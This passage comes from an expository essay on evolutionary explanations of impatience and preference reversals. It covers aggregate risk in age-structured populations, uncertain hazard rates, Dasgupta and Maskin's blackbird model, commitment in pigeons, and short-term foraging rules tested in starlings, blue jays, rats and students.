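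Delaying a birth from age one to age two needs more compensation than delaying it from age two to age three because young adults have higher reproductive value. They have more births ahead of them, so a bad year for their survival harms the population more than an equally bad year for older adults. The first delay exposes the birth to this more harmful kind of shock. A birth planned for age two is already exposed to it, so delaying that birth to age three adds exposure only to the less harmful kind.

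Like the falling rate that Rogers found, this one only resembles present bias. It depends on a person's age and not on how far off the births are, so Robson and Samuelson state that their model produces no preference reversals.

The pattern isn't general, either. Robson and Samuelson give a counterexample in which newborns' chances depend on the age of their parents, perhaps because older parents are bigger and feed them better. Each parental age group has its own good and bad years, survival at all other ages is steady, and parents of every age have the same number of young. In a growing population, young parents outnumber old ones, so a bad year for their babies kills more newborns. Early births are therefore riskier, which gives parents a reason to delay. That reason is strongest at young ages and fades later, so the discount rate rises with age. Robson and Samuelson use this case, which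 they don't present as realistic, to show that whether discount rates rise or fall with age depends on which survival rates vary.

### The dispute over continuous time

The argument that shared risk slows growth assumes that time moves in steps, such as years or generations. In *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, Robatto and Szentes (2017) instead model births and deaths as happening continuously, at rates that depend on the environment. When shared conditions change those rates, selection favours the same attitude to shared risk as to independent risk.

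Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, trace much of the disagreement to the choice of comparison. Both sides agree about what happens to a fluctuating population, but they compare it with different steady ones. A population that multiplies by 1.5 in a year has a continuous growth rate of 0.41, and one that shrinks to 0.6 of its size has a rate of −0.51. The average of the two rates is −0.05, and a population that alternates between them shrinks at that rate. It therefore suffers no penalty compared with a steady population with the same average rate, but it does compared with one that multiplies by the average factor, 1.05, each year.

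Robson and Samuelson show that shared risk to birth rates slows growth even in continuous time if animals cannot breed as soon as they are born. Suppose women start having children at 15, and conditions switch very rarely between a birth rate of 0.05 daughters a year and one of 0.15. Ignoring deaths, the population grows by about 3.1% a year in the poor conditions and 6.1% in the good ones, for an average of 4.6%. A constant birth rate of 0.10 would give 4.8%. If newborns could breed at once, growth would equal the birth rate, so fluctuation would not change average growth.

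But age structure does not always make shared risk harmful. Robson and Samuelson find that small, rare, shared changes in the birth rate at a single age speed up population growth if that age is young and slow it if that age is old. In a simple population with constant birth and death rates, the dividing line is the population's average age. A rise in births makes the population grow faster, which increases the proportion of young individuals, so extra births at young ages lead to still more births.

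Small, rare, shared changes in the mortality rate at any single age also speed up growth, partly because survival is a curved function of the mortality rate. If the rate is 0 half the time and 1.4 the other half, average survival is about 62%, compared with 50% at a steady rate of 0.7. Equal changes in the mortality rate at every age have no effect on growth.

The dispute makes little difference to the Ache calculation. Robatto and Szentes treat natural disasters, which cut the population instantly, separately from changes in birth and death rates, and they agree that selection favours less tolerance of shared risk when it takes the form of disasters. Whether we measure mortality as a rate or a chance changes only how we describe the extra discounting, because birth rates determine the discount rate that selection favours. A year in which half the population dies has a mortality rate of ln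 2, or 0.69, so the average mortality rate in that version is 5.4%, although an individual's average chance of dying is 4.4%. If we use the average rate, the growth-plus-mortality rule gives 5.5% again, and the excess disappears.

### An experiment on shared risk

If shared risks slowed our ancestors' population growth, people today might dislike them more than equally large private ones. Oprea and Robalino tested this in 2024, in an experiment that Robson and Robalino describe. A subject stacks up to 50 boxes, and a laser fires at a random height. She earns a fixed sum for each box if the laser misses the stack and nothing if it hits. Someone who cares only about average earnings should stack 25 boxes. Subjects playing alone stacked 19.5 on average.

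Each subject also played one of three social versions:

- In the first, the subject's choice set the height of her own stack and those of 30 other people, and one laser decided the outcome for all 31.
- In the second, she chose only her own stack, but saw the stacks of 30 others who faced the same laser.
- The third was like the second, except that her stack hung from the ceiling, so that she tended to win when the others lost.

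In all three, a given number of boxes carried the same odds for her as when she played alone, so standard economic theory predicts the same choice every time.

Subjects took less risk when their payoffs rose and fell with other people's. This held both when they chose for the group, where they might simply have been careful with other people's money, and when they chose only for themselves. When their payoffs moved in the opposite direction to other people's, they took slightly more risk than when alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. So merely seeing other people's choices does not seem to have made them cautious.

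The effect was small. Oprea and Robalino summarise each subject's attitude with a number r, which is 1 for someone indifferent to risk and lower for someone who avoids it. The average was 0.738 when subjects played alone and 0.0118 lower when they chose for the group. Robson and Robalino compare this drop with the gap between men and women, but by the formula for r, the drop is only about a fifth of a box.

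The theory also concerns risks shared by a whole population, but 30 strangers are too few to affect anyone's long-run share of descendants. Oprea and Robalino therefore suppose that selection produced a rule of thumb that people also apply in small groups. The subjects chose between risks rather than dates, so a dislike of shared losses is at best indirect evidence that shared disasters made people impatient.

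## Can uncertain rewards explain preference reversals?

Shared disasters can raise the discount rate, but models of them leave the rate constant or tie it to age, so nobody in them abandons a plan. The models also deal with births, whereas most experiments offer food or money. Food and money can disappear while their owner waits, since a rival may raid a food store or a borrower may default on a loan. Some biologists and economists have argued that this kind of uncertainty explains why discount rates fall with delay and why animals change their minds as a reward gets close.

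### Known and unknown risks of loss

Dasgupta and Maskin describe a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. At any moment a flock of crows, which eat unripe fruit, may arrive and eat them all. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the crows come, given that they have not come yet. If it is a constant h, the chance that the berries are still there after t days is e⁻ʰᵗ. With h = 0.1 per day, that is 0.37 after ten days, so the bird should value berries that will ripen in ten days 37% as much as berries that are ripe now. This is exponential discounting, so the bird's preferences never reverse.

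In 1998 Peter Sozou, an evolutionary theorist, asked what happens if the hazard is constant but the animal does not know what it is. In *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates*, he gave the animal a spread of beliefs about h. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) sets out his main case, an exponential distribution with mean k. Low hazards are the likeliest and high ones become steadily rarer. To find the overall chance that the reward survives for t days, the animal weights the survival chance at each possible hazard by the probability of that hazard:

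∫ (1/k) exp(−h/k) × exp(−ht) dh = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

Integrating over all hazards from zero upwards gives the hyperbolic curve. Psychologists usually estimate k from choices, but here it is the average hazard. With k = 0.1 per day, a reward due in ten days keeps half its value, compared with 37% when the animal knows that the hazard is 0.1. A reward due in fifty days keeps 17%, compared with less than 1%.

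Long delays reduce a reward's value less when the hazard is unknown, because a reward that lasts fifty days probably faced a low hazard all along. In Sozou's distribution, the true hazard has a 39% chance of being less than half the average. The discount curve depends on how unsure the animal is about the hazard. If the standard deviation of its beliefs is half the mean, rather than equal to it, a ten-day delay leaves 41% of the value, which is close to the result under exponential discounting.

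### Why the plan survives

Sozou's animal is more patient about distant choices than near ones, but this does not make it break its plans. In the first example of a preference reversal, a person with k = 0.2 per day took 10 today over 15 in five days, but preferred the 15 when both were thirty days further off. Suppose k is her average estimate of an unknown hazard. If thirty days pass and both rewards are still on offer, she has learned that the hazard is probably low. Her beliefs still follow an exponential distribution, but after s days without a loss its mean has fallen from k to k/(1 + ks), here from 0.2 to 0.029. The chance that the 15 will last another five days is now 0.875, so it is worth 13.1 to her, and she waits for it instead of taking the 10.

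In general, once s days have passed, she values a reward of size A due on day T at

A × (1 + ks)/(1 + kT)

The factor (1 + ks) is the same for every reward, so it cannot change which one she prefers. She would take the 10 only if she forgot the thirty days and started again with k = 0.2, as the textbook hyperbolic discounter does. She is like the student who was not sure the experimenter would come back.

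Dasgupta and Maskin make a stronger objection, that the animal should grow more patient as the date nears. In the example, though, her preference gets no stronger. The 15 is worth 1.31 times as much as the 10 both at the start and on day thirty, because her original comparison already took into account that the choice would matter only if the rewards lasted thirty days, in which case the hazard was probably low.

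Their stronger version holds if waiting gives her extra evidence. Suppose each reward faces a separate risk, at the same unknown rate. Two rewards that have each lasted thirty days are better evidence of safety than one, so the 15 is now worth 13.9, or 1.39 times as much as the 10. Neither version gives her a reason to switch to the smaller reward.

Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proved more generally that someone who updates her beliefs correctly keeps to her plans if she discounts exponentially for delay alone, whatever pattern the hazard follows. He also noted that all the experiments he knew of on falling discount rates had tested people at a single sitting, so Sozou's account was enough to explain them.

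Halevy noted that the idea is hard to apply to death, because the risk of dying rises with age after childhood. He answered that people differ in frailty and don't know how frail they are. Each year a person survives is evidence that she is robust, and if she learns this quickly enough, her estimate of her risk of dying can fall even as she gets older.

In *Subjective Hazard Rates Rationalize “Irrational” Temporal Preferences*, Luhmann and Bixter (2014) examined whether people believe that a reward that has lasted is likely to keep lasting. They asked 42 students about six everyday situations, such as whether an open seat in a college course would stay open a little longer. On a scale from 0 (very unlikely) to 1 (very likely), the average answer was 0.48 when the situation had lasted a short time and 0.53 when it had lasted a long time. The difference is in the direction Sozou's explanation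 predicts, but it is small.

Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007), in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, tested the link to choice more directly. Students in Tokyo chose between imaginary sums of money now and later, then estimated their chance of getting the later sums. Their estimates fell hyperbolically with delay, and students whose estimates fell faster also discounted more steeply. But discounting did not correlate significantly with how strongly students marked rewards down for perceived risk, and Takahashi and colleagues concluded that caution about the future does not account for impatience. With about thirty students, the lack of a significant correlation is weak evidence for that conclusion. The correlation they did find is also doubtful because, as Luhmann and Bixter point out, the students gave their estimates after making their choices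 and were told to think back to those choices.

### Rewards that may come early

To get a real change of mind, Dasgupta and Maskin made the reward's arrival time uncertain. The blackbird expects the raspberries to ripen at a particular hour, but they might ripen sooner. A blackberry bush further off has richer fruit that will probably ripen later. The blackbird can watch only one bush, because ripe fruit on the other will be gone before the bird gets there.

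Suppose that the raspberries are worth 10 and should ripen at hour 6, and that the blackberries are worth 14 and should ripen at hour 12. Crows arrive at a rate h of 0.1 per hour. Until the expected time, each bush has a probability q of 0.05 per hour of ripening early, so the raspberries have a 30% chance of being early and the blackberries a 60% chance. For fruit of value V expected at hour T, the expected payoff is

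V × [(q/h)(1 − e⁻ʰᵀ) + (1 − qT)e⁻ʰᵀ]

The first term in the brackets covers fruit that ripens early, and the second covers fruit that ripens on time. For the raspberries, the two terms are 0.226 and 0.384, so the payoff is 6.10. The payoff for the blackberries is 6.58, so the bird should watch them.

If neither bush has ripened by hour 5, the chance of early ripening in each remaining hour rises from 0.05 to 0.05/0.75, or 0.067, because ripening in the first five hours has been ruled out. The raspberries are now worth 9.08 and the blackberries 8.41, so a bird that can choose again should switch to the raspberries. The two bushes are worth the same at about two and three-quarter hours.

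The switch makes sense because the extra wait for the blackberries has grown. At the start, the bird's expected wait was 5.1 hours for raspberries and 8.4 for blackberries, a difference of 3.3 hours. By hour 5, the expected waits are 1.0 and 5.4 hours, a difference of 4.4. Much of the appeal of the blackberries was that they might ripen early, and they haven't ripened in the first five hours. The raspberries haven't either, but they were due soon anyway.

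So the bird changes its preference without making a mistake, and it would not want to prevent itself from switching. In Sozou's model, by contrast, the animal's ranking never changes. If the bird knew that the crows would become less dangerous as the season went on, it would discount distant rewards less, but its ranking of the bushes would still not change, because both face the same crows on the same days.

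The result depends on how the chances of early ripening compare. If only the raspberries could ripen early during some period, an uneventful wait would be bad news only about the raspberries. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that the bird switches at most once, and only towards the sooner reward, if two conditions hold at every moment. The sooner reward must be at least as likely to arrive as the later one, but the later reward's chance of arriving multiplied by its size must be greater than the sooner reward's. With rewards of 10 and 14, the blackberries' chance of ripening in the next moment must therefore be between 71% and 100% of the raspberries' chance. They consider these conditions fairly natural. Other patterns may also produce a switch, but when two rewards are close in size, the range that guarantees one is narrow.

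Dasgupta and Maskin use the same mathematics to explain why people put off unpleasant tasks, such as a tax return, as the date approaches. Their explanation requires some chance that the task will come early, so it fits a job that somebody else may demand at any moment better than paperwork with a fixed date.

### The same urge in a laboratory

The bird's switch becomes a mistake when there is no uncertainty. Dasgupta and Maskin suppose that an animal can judge how big a reward is and roughly when it will come, but cannot tell how likely it is to come early. Selection therefore gives the animal urges that suit the average chance its ancestors faced. In an experiment, food arrives exactly on schedule, and no crows come. This table shows what the two bushes are worth under different conditions.

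| Conditions | Raspberries, hour 0 | Blackberries, hour 0 | Raspberries, hour 5 | Blackberries, hour 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early ripening and crows | 6.10 | 6.58 | 9.08 | 8.41 |
| Crows only | 5.49 | 4.22 | 9.05 | 6.95 |
| Neither | 10 | 14 | 10 | 14 |

Without either risk, the blackberries are better throughout. A bird with the inherited urge still starts with the blackberries but switches after about two and three-quarter hours, so it gets 10 instead of 14. If it could commit at the start to not switching, it would gain 4.

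Removing early ripening alone does not have this effect. If the crows remain, the raspberries are better at every hour. The bird then makes a mistake at the start, when it follows its inherited urge to the blackberries, and corrects it by switching later. In this example, commitment benefits the bird only if the hazard is below about 5.6% an hour.

Pigeons sometimes commit themselves to a larger, later reward. In a 1972 experiment, Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green gave pigeons an early choice between two keys. After a wait, one key led to a choice between a small immediate reward and a large delayed one. The other led, after the same wait, to only the large delayed reward. When the wait was short, the pigeons picked the key that kept both options open, and then took the small reward. When the wait was long, they picked the key that left only the large one.

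In George Ainslie's 1974 experiment, pigeons got a small reward if they pecked a key and a large, later one if they held off. Most of the birds pecked on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then added a key of another colour that the pigeons could peck earlier to stop the tempting option from appearing. Three of the ten pigeons pecked it consistently. They left it alone when it had no such effect, so its colour was not what attracted them.

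Dasgupta and Maskin summarise this line of research in simplified form. Pigeons that began with the larger reward often switched to the smaller one, but few switched the other way. Few birds used the commitment key much in early rounds. Most of those that came to use it regularly had often switched, and a large share of the frequent switchers ended up using it. In Dasgupta and Maskin's interpretation, each pigeon starts with an urge suited to the wild and must learn from experience that the laboratory is different.

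The pigeons' behaviour fits this reading, but it also fits others. Any animal that prefers the larger reward from a distance and the smaller one up close has a use for the commitment key, whatever the origin of its preferences. The slow start is not strong evidence either, because a pigeon has to learn what a key does before it can use it. In Ainslie's experiment, most birds never learned to commit themselves.

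Committing does not seem to remove the urge. In *Commitment using punishment* (1996), pigeons could choose a condition in which taking the smaller, sooner reward brought a punishment. Some that chose it still occasionally took the small reward and were punished. People show a similar pattern. In *Restricting Temptations*, people chose the larger, later reward more often when they could rule out the smaller one in advance than when they had to resist it throughout the wait, and those who were worst at resisting gained the most.

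### Are the risks part of the preference?

Robson and Samuelson give two reasons for not explaining time preference in this way. One is that Sozou, Dasgupta and Maskin all assume that selection favours whoever gets the most food in total, whereas in a model of population growth, selection favours discounting even when nothing is uncertain. This matters little for berries, because at the discount rate of 5.5% a year that Robson and Robalino derived for the Ache, a twelve-hour delay reduces a reward's value by less than 0.01%.

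Their other, more serious reason is that economists usually keep what a person wants separate from the options she faces. The chance that crows will come is a fact about the berries, so a person who knows the berries are safe should stop worrying about crows. Dasgupta and Maskin put the ancestral risk into the preference, so that people treat a safe reward as if it carried the risks of its wild equivalent. Robson and Samuelson accept that evolution may have done this, but first want to know whether behaviour can be explained without it.

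A theory that puts features of the options into preferences is hard to refute, because almost any odd choice would have been sensible in some ancestral environment. But some animals do have fixed urges, which are preferences with facts about their ancestral environment built in. Evidence that animals faced the kind of uncertainty the theory assumes would help to test it. Dasgupta and Maskin call for such evidence, and suggest that species whose usual choices do not meet their conditions might show no reversals.

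### Do animals treat delay as danger?

If animals prefer immediate rewards because an interruption may prevent them from collecting delayed food, more interruptions should make them less patient. Before 2008, no experiment on this preference had included interruptions. In *The discounting-by-interruptions hypothesis*, Henly, Ostdiek and colleagues (2008) modeled the frequency and duration of interruptions and varied both in an experiment with captive blue jays. The birds' choices did not support the hypothesis.

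This is evidence against the idea that blue jays adjust their patience to the interruptions they meet. It is weaker evidence against the idea that natural selection fixed an urge long ago, since a fixed urge would not respond to conditions in an aviary. But anyone who proposes a fixed urge has to explain why pigeons can learn to use a commitment key while blue jays do not learn that waiting has become riskier.

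An experiment with pigeons suggests that uncertainty isn't the only reason animals dislike delay. In *Hungry pigeons prefer sooner rare food over later likely food*, birds could work either to shorten the wait for food that seldom came or to raise the chance of food after a long wait. They preferred to shorten the wait, although raising the chance yielded slightly more food for their effort. If they disliked delay only because it made food less certain, they should have been at least as willing to work for a higher chance of food. The experiment isn't decisive, because making the food certain took a great deal of pecking, and the birds may not have been able to tell how much was needed.

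The risk of loss in these models also does not explain by itself how people respond to uncertain timing. A constant hazard makes an unpredictable arrival time attractive, because an early arrival saves more value than an equally late one loses. The blackberries, with an average wait of 8.4 hours, are worth 6.58 to the bird at the start. If they were certain to ripen at exactly 8.4 hours, they would be worth only 6.04. Yet people tend to avoid rewards with uncertain dates. *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025) accounts for this by assuming that people respond to the hazard and also anticipate the good or bad surprise of finding out when the reward will come. If they give enough weight to the bad surprise, they prefer a fixed date.

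### Could selection fail to see distant rewards?

In the models so far, impatience was useful in the wild. Villmoare, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary origins of temporal discounting*, argue instead that it is often a flaw that selection does not easily remove. They simulated a population of 500 individuals on a line that represents time. The population starts at a point where its old way of life no longer works. A modest reward lies nearby and a larger one further along. Individuals do not move, but those nearer a reward survive and breed more, and their offspring land at small random distances from them. Over 5,000 generations the population shifts along the line.

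The population usually stopped at the near reward. When the far reward was twice as distant, it had to be about 1.5 to 2.5 times as large to draw the population to it. At three or four times the distance, it sometimes had to be twenty times as large. Uncertainty made the far reward harder to reach, especially when that reward was sometimes missing altogether. With no uncertainty, the population could reach rewards up to 4 times as distant as the near one on average, about the limit of what Villmoare and colleagues simulated. At a middling level of uncertainty, it could reach rewards only 2.3 times as distant, and at the highest level 1.4 times, however large the reward.

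Villmoare and colleagues contrast this with bodily growth, where selection does act over long periods. Some cicadas spend 17 years underground before they emerge, and the wait is worthwhile because the benefit reliably arrives. A scrub-jay that hides food benefits only if the food is still there when it returns.

The simulation shows how hard it is for a population to leave a good solution for a better one when the steps between them are worse, a problem the geneticist Sewall Wright described in 1932. The line is labelled "time", but a population crossing it is not the same as an animal waiting. A bird that waits ten seconds for a second seed crosses the gap within its own life, so its descendants don't have to pass through many generations of worse results. If a slightly more patient bird gets slightly more food, selection can favour patience by small steps. The simulation therefore supports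 the claim that selection sometimes gets stuck, but it doesn't show that impatience is an example. It also doesn't explain why an animal would make a patient plan and then drop it.

### Growth against discounting

In November 2026, Tannira and Bettencourt put many of these cases under one rule. A reward usually grows if its owner leaves it alone, but she discounts its value for the delay. She should wait while the reward's growth rate exceeds her discount rate, and collect when the two are equal. Suppose a store of food starts from nothing and grows by one unit a day, and she discounts at a constant 5% a day. She should collect on day 20. Between days 15 and 20, the store grows by 33%, more than the 28% needed to make up for five days' delay, but between days 20 and 25 it grows by only 25%.

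Her choices go from patient to impatient although her discount rate never changes, because the same daily addition is a shrinking proportion of what is already there. She has kept to her plan, since she already knew on day 5 that she would stop on day 20, but an experimenter who recorded only her choices might think that she had lost her self-control.

Growth alone cannot explain the standard reversal, in which both rewards are fixed. Going from 10 to 15 in five days is growth of 8.1% a day, even if both dates are a month later. The discount rate therefore has to fall with delay, and Tannira and Bettencourt derive this from uncertain hazards in the same way as Sozou. With k = 0.2, the average discount rate over the first five days is 13.9% a day, so the person takes the 10. Between days 30 and 35 it is 2.7%, so she prefers to wait. The same objection applies because the mathematics is the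 same. Someone who keeps track of the risk will not later switch to the 10.

The rule is more useful for explaining how strong impatience is. Swings in the size of a reward reduce its effective growth for anyone who dislikes risk. If a reward grows by 8% a year on average but its growth varies by about 40 percentage points from year to year, a person with a moderate dislike of risk should treat it as not growing at all. Food spoils while money can earn interest, so people may seem much more impatient about food even if they discount both at the same rate. Measuring only discount rates in an experiment can't show whether the reward grows slowly or the person discounts fast. Tannira and Bettencourt suggest that effects like these, added to mortality, could account for the gap between death rates and measured impatience, at least over short periods, but they do not test this against data.

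They also say they have not derived beta-delta present bias. Their analysis does not cover the way animals usually meet food in nature, where an animal repeatedly decides whether to stay with what it has found or move on. In that setting, a rule that looks impulsive may bring in the most food even without discounting.

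## Are impulsive animals following good foraging rules?

In the standard self-control experiment, an animal pecks a key or presses a lever to choose between a smaller amount of food sooner and a larger amount later. After eating, it waits and then chooses again, over many trials. Stevens and Stephens (2010), in *The Adaptive Nature of Impulsivity*, call a choice impulsive if the animal takes the smaller-sooner option when the larger-later one would bring in more food in the long run.

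Rats and pigeons are very impulsive by this definition. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* (Carter, Pedersen and McCullough, 2015) cites experiments in which the larger, later option gave three times as much food, yet rats chose it only 20% of the time and pigeons only 3%. In one of these experiments, the pigeons collected about a third of the food they could have had.

Animals do much better when they look for food in something like natural conditions. A woodpecker finds grubs quickly on a fresh tree and more slowly as it uses the tree up, so it has to decide when to fly to another. Suppose a tree yields 8 grubs in the first minute, 4 in the second, 2 in the third and 1 in the fourth. If the next tree is half a minute away, the bird does best to leave after one minute, collecting 8 grubs every minute and a half. If the flight takes five minutes, it should stay for three, collecting 14 grubs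 every eight minutes. As this calculation predicts, animals of many species stay longer in a cluster of food, which biologists call a patch, when the next one is further away. In the self-control experiment, the pause between trials corresponds to the flight, but Stevens and Stephens report that lengthening the pause has almost no effect on what animals choose.

### Long-run and short-term rates

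The long-run reward rate is total food divided by total time, including travel and pauses. Suppose an animal can choose between 2 units of food after 5 seconds and 4 units after 15, with a 30-second pause between trials. If it always takes the smaller reward, it gets 2 units every 35 seconds, or 0.057 per second. If it always takes the larger one, it gets 4 units every 45 seconds, or 0.089 per second, which is over 50% more food in the same time.

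The short-term rate counts only the delay between the choice and the food. For the smaller reward it is 2/5, or 0.40 per second, and for the larger it is 4/15, or 0.27. An animal that picks the higher short-term rate therefore takes the smaller reward. It would wait for the larger one only if it arrived within 10 seconds, although waiting up to 40 seconds is worthwhile in the long run.

This rule also produces preference reversals. Dividing food by delay ranks rewards almost as the hyperbola V = A/(1 + kD) does, except at very short delays, where the 1 in the denominator matters. If both delays in the example grow by more than five seconds, the animal switches to the larger reward. A psychologist could fit a hyperbola to its choices and find a steep discount rate, even though the animal does not discount and only ignores the pause.

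Bateson and Kacelnik (1996), in *Rate currencies and the foraging starling*, tested which rate of food intake starlings follow. Six wild-caught birds chose between two coloured keys, with a 40-second pause after each meal. The variable key gave five units of food after either 2.5 or 60.5 seconds, with equal probability. The fixed key gave the same amount after a set delay. If a bird chose the variable key in both of two test trials, a computer shortened the set delay by a second. If it chose the fixed key in both, the computer lengthened the delay by a second. Over many sessions, the delay settled around the length at which the bird valued the two keys equally.

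A bird that cares about the long-run rate should settle at 31.5 seconds, the average of the two delays. A bird that works out a rate for each meal and then averages the rates should settle at 4.8 seconds. Five units in 2.5 seconds is 2 per second, five in 60.5 seconds is 0.08, and the average is 1.04, the same rate as five units after a fixed delay of 4.8 seconds. The starlings settled at 5.6 seconds on average. If they had counted the whole trial, including the pause, in each rate, they would have settled at about 20.7 seconds. So the starlings were short-sighted in two ways. They left out the pause, and they gave a quick meal much more weight than the time it saved justified.

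Bateson and Kacelnik suggest that the birds ignored the pause because it comes after the food, so a bird never chooses to enter it. Free-living animals may never have to wait after a meal before making their next decision. If so, selection would not have favored counting such waits, though Bateson and Kacelnik say that nobody has tested this. They doubt that the birds were allowing for the risk of losing the food, because the food came every time over thousands of trials.

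### The same rule in a patch

In 2001, Stephens and Anderson argued that the short-term rule serves animals well in a patch but badly in the standard experiment. In a patch version of the example, the animal travels for 30 seconds, searches for 5 and finds 2 units of food. It can then stay for 10 more seconds to get another 2 units, or leave and find 2 units in a new patch after 30 + 5 = 35 seconds. The short-term rate is 2/10, or 0.20 per second, for staying and 2/35, or 0.057, for leaving, so the animal stays. Always staying brings in 4 units every 45 seconds and always leaving brings in 2 every 35, the same returns as the two keys gave. With the keys, the short-term rule made the animal lose more than a third of its possible food, but in the patch it leads the animal to the better option.

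The short-term rule always picks the long-run optimum in a patch of this kind. Let B₁ be the first helping and t₁ the time it takes to find, B₂ the second helping and t₂ the extra time it takes, and τ (tau) the travel time between patches. In the long run, always staying beats always leaving if

(B₁ + B₂)/(τ + t₁ + t₂) > B₁/(τ + t₁)

Multiplying both sides by both denominators gives

B₁(τ + t₁) + B₂(τ + t₁) > B₁(τ + t₁) + B₁t₂

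The term B₁(τ + t₁) appears on both sides and cancels. Dividing what remains by t₂(τ + t₁) gives

B₂/t₂ > B₁/(τ + t₁)

The left side is the short-term rate for staying, and the right side is the short-term rate for leaving. An animal that compares the two therefore maximises its long-run rate without calculating it. In the standard experiment, the animal chooses after the pause, so it compares B₁/t₁ with (B₁ + B₂)/(t₁ + t₂), neither of which includes τ.

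This difference can also lead an animal to break a plan. If the animal could choose between the two keys at the start of the pause, the rewards would be 35 and 45 seconds away, and the short-term rule would lead it to choose the larger one. When the pause ends, the same rule leads it to choose the smaller one. In the patch, the animal always makes the same choice at the start of the journey as it does after the first helping. The short-term rule therefore explains why Rachlin and Green's pigeons committed themselves to the larger reward only when the choice was still some time away.

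In 2004, Stephens, Kerr and Fernández-Juricic described more generally when the rule works. An animal has a default activity, such as searching, and occasionally meets an opportunity to do something else. It returns to the default whether or not it takes the opportunity, so a short-sighted choice commits it to little. Choices about which prey to chase or whether to accept a mate often have this structure. Choices that permanently rule out the alternative, like the choice between two keys, may be rare in nature.

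They also argued that the short-term rule can beat a direct comparison of long-run rates, because animals judge long intervals less accurately than short ones. Stevens and Stephens illustrate this with delays of 3 and 5 seconds, which become 11 and 13 once the animal adds an 8-second pause to each. If its typical timing error is 20% of the interval, it will mistake 5 seconds for the shorter delay about 4% of the time, and 13 seconds for the shorter one about 28% of the time. This helps only when the two rules favour the same option. In the example with 2 and 4 units, more accurate timing would make the animal choose the worse option more consistently.

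### Blue jays in both versions

Stephens and Anderson tested their idea by giving captive blue jays a two-key version and a patch version of the same problem. In both versions, the jays could get two pellets after 5 or 50 seconds or four after 60 or 90 seconds, with pauses of 30, 60 or 90 seconds. The experiment used all twelve combinations of these times. In the patch version, a jay hopped to a perch, received two pellets, and then either waited for two more or started again.

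In the patch version, the jays mostly chose whichever option had the higher long-run rate, and their preference was strong when the difference was large. In the two-key version, they responded only weakly to the long-run rate and often took the smaller reward when the larger one was better. This fits the idea of a single short-term rule, but not perfectly, because the jays' choices were less orderly than the rule predicts. A bird that followed it exactly would have chosen the wrong option in only three of the twelve two-key treatments, all of them with a five-second delay to the smaller reward.

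Stephens and McLinn (2003), in *Choice and context*, tested the single rule directly, and the jays' choices did not support it. In part of the test, a jay got four pellets first and could then stay in the patch for two more or leave for a new patch with four. Under the short-term rule, this is the same comparison as in the two-key version, so the jays should have behaved the same way in both, but they chose the larger reward much more often in the patch version. Leaving was not necessarily good foraging. If the extra two pellets take 5 seconds and four pellets in a new patch take 60, staying brings in 6 pellets every 65 seconds, while leaving brings in 4 every 60.

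Stephens and McLinn did find support for one assumption of the theory, that travel and search count as one delay, τ + t₁. When they varied the mix of travel and search but kept the total the same, the jays' choices did not change. If the single rule fails, it is probably not because the birds treat these two parts differently.

### Do animals misjudge the pause?

An animal might also take the smaller reward because it has not learned how long the pause is. In many experiments the pause is longer after the smaller reward, so that all trials last equally long and the larger reward is always better. Suppose every trial lasts 30 seconds. The animal can have 2 units of food after 5 seconds, followed by a 25-second pause, or 4 units after 15 seconds, followed by a 15-second pause. If it counts each second of the pause as less than a seventh of a second, it will take the smaller reward, although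 the larger one would give it twice as much food.

In 2013, Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden argued that monkeys underestimate delays after a reward in this way. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (Kane, Bornstein and colleagues, 2019) describes this work and an earlier study by Pearson's group. The monkeys became more patient when a visible cue showed how long the pause would last, or when they got a small reward at the end of it. We should expect this if the animals had trouble learning the pause, but not if evolution had fixed a rule that ignores time after food. The review *Time discounting and time preference in animals* concludes that animals may discount only weakly, or not at all, and that experiments that overlook this error may greatly overstate their impatience.

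People can learn quite well to take the pause into account. In an experiment that Carter and colleagues describe, people chose between 4 points at once and 10 points after 15 seconds, with each point worth a cent. In the group with no pause after the smaller reward, only one person ever waited, and on only a third of the trials. In the group with a 15-second pause after it, everyone waited on the vast majority of trials. Fitting a discount curve to these choices would make the two groups appear to differ greatly in patience, although the experimenters had assigned people to them at random.

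### Students in patches

Carter and colleagues ran both versions of Stephens and Anderson's task with students at the University of Miami. In each version, each student chose ten times between 25 cents and 50 cents. In the patch version, they received 25 cents and then chose whether to wait for another 25. The smaller sum took 5 or 50 seconds and the larger took 60 or 90, with a pause of 30 or 90 seconds. In the first experiment, 216 students walked between cubicles to collect their rewards, and in the second, 163 students sat at a computer.

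Students responded to the long-run rate in both versions, but more strongly in the patch. In the two-key version, each extra cent per minute that the larger reward offered raised the odds of choosing it by about 6%. In the patch version, it raised the odds by a further 4% to 5%. Two programming errors affected the first experiment, including one that cut some 90-second pauses to 30 seconds, but the second experiment gave much the same result.

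Unlike the pigeons, the students erred toward the larger reward. In the two-key version, they chose it about twice as often as the smaller one when both options yielded the same amount in the long run, and about equally often when the smaller reward was better. They weren't impulsive in that version, so the patch version did not make them less impulsive. The coins were also only pictures on a screen during the session, so the students had no tempting reward to resist. The difference between versions may not be reliable either, since Seinstra and colleagues found none when they compared people's choices in 2018.

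### Rats that stay too long

In 2016, Carter and Redish found that rats tolerated a longer delay to the larger reward in the patch task than in the two-option task. They also found that discount curves fitted to rats' choices in one task failed to predict their behaviour in the other. Kane and colleagues argue instead that rats have the same bias in both tasks, and that the earlier models failed to capture it because they included only the next reward and used discount curves that were too simple.

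Kane and colleagues' rats pressed a lever for sugar water and got a little less with each press. To move on, a rat poked its nose into a hole at the back of the chamber and waited for a full patch. The rats broadly followed foraging theory. They stayed longer in richer patches, and they stayed for about two more presses when travel took 30 seconds instead of 10. But in that experiment they stayed in each patch an average of 3.4 presses longer than the best policy would have.

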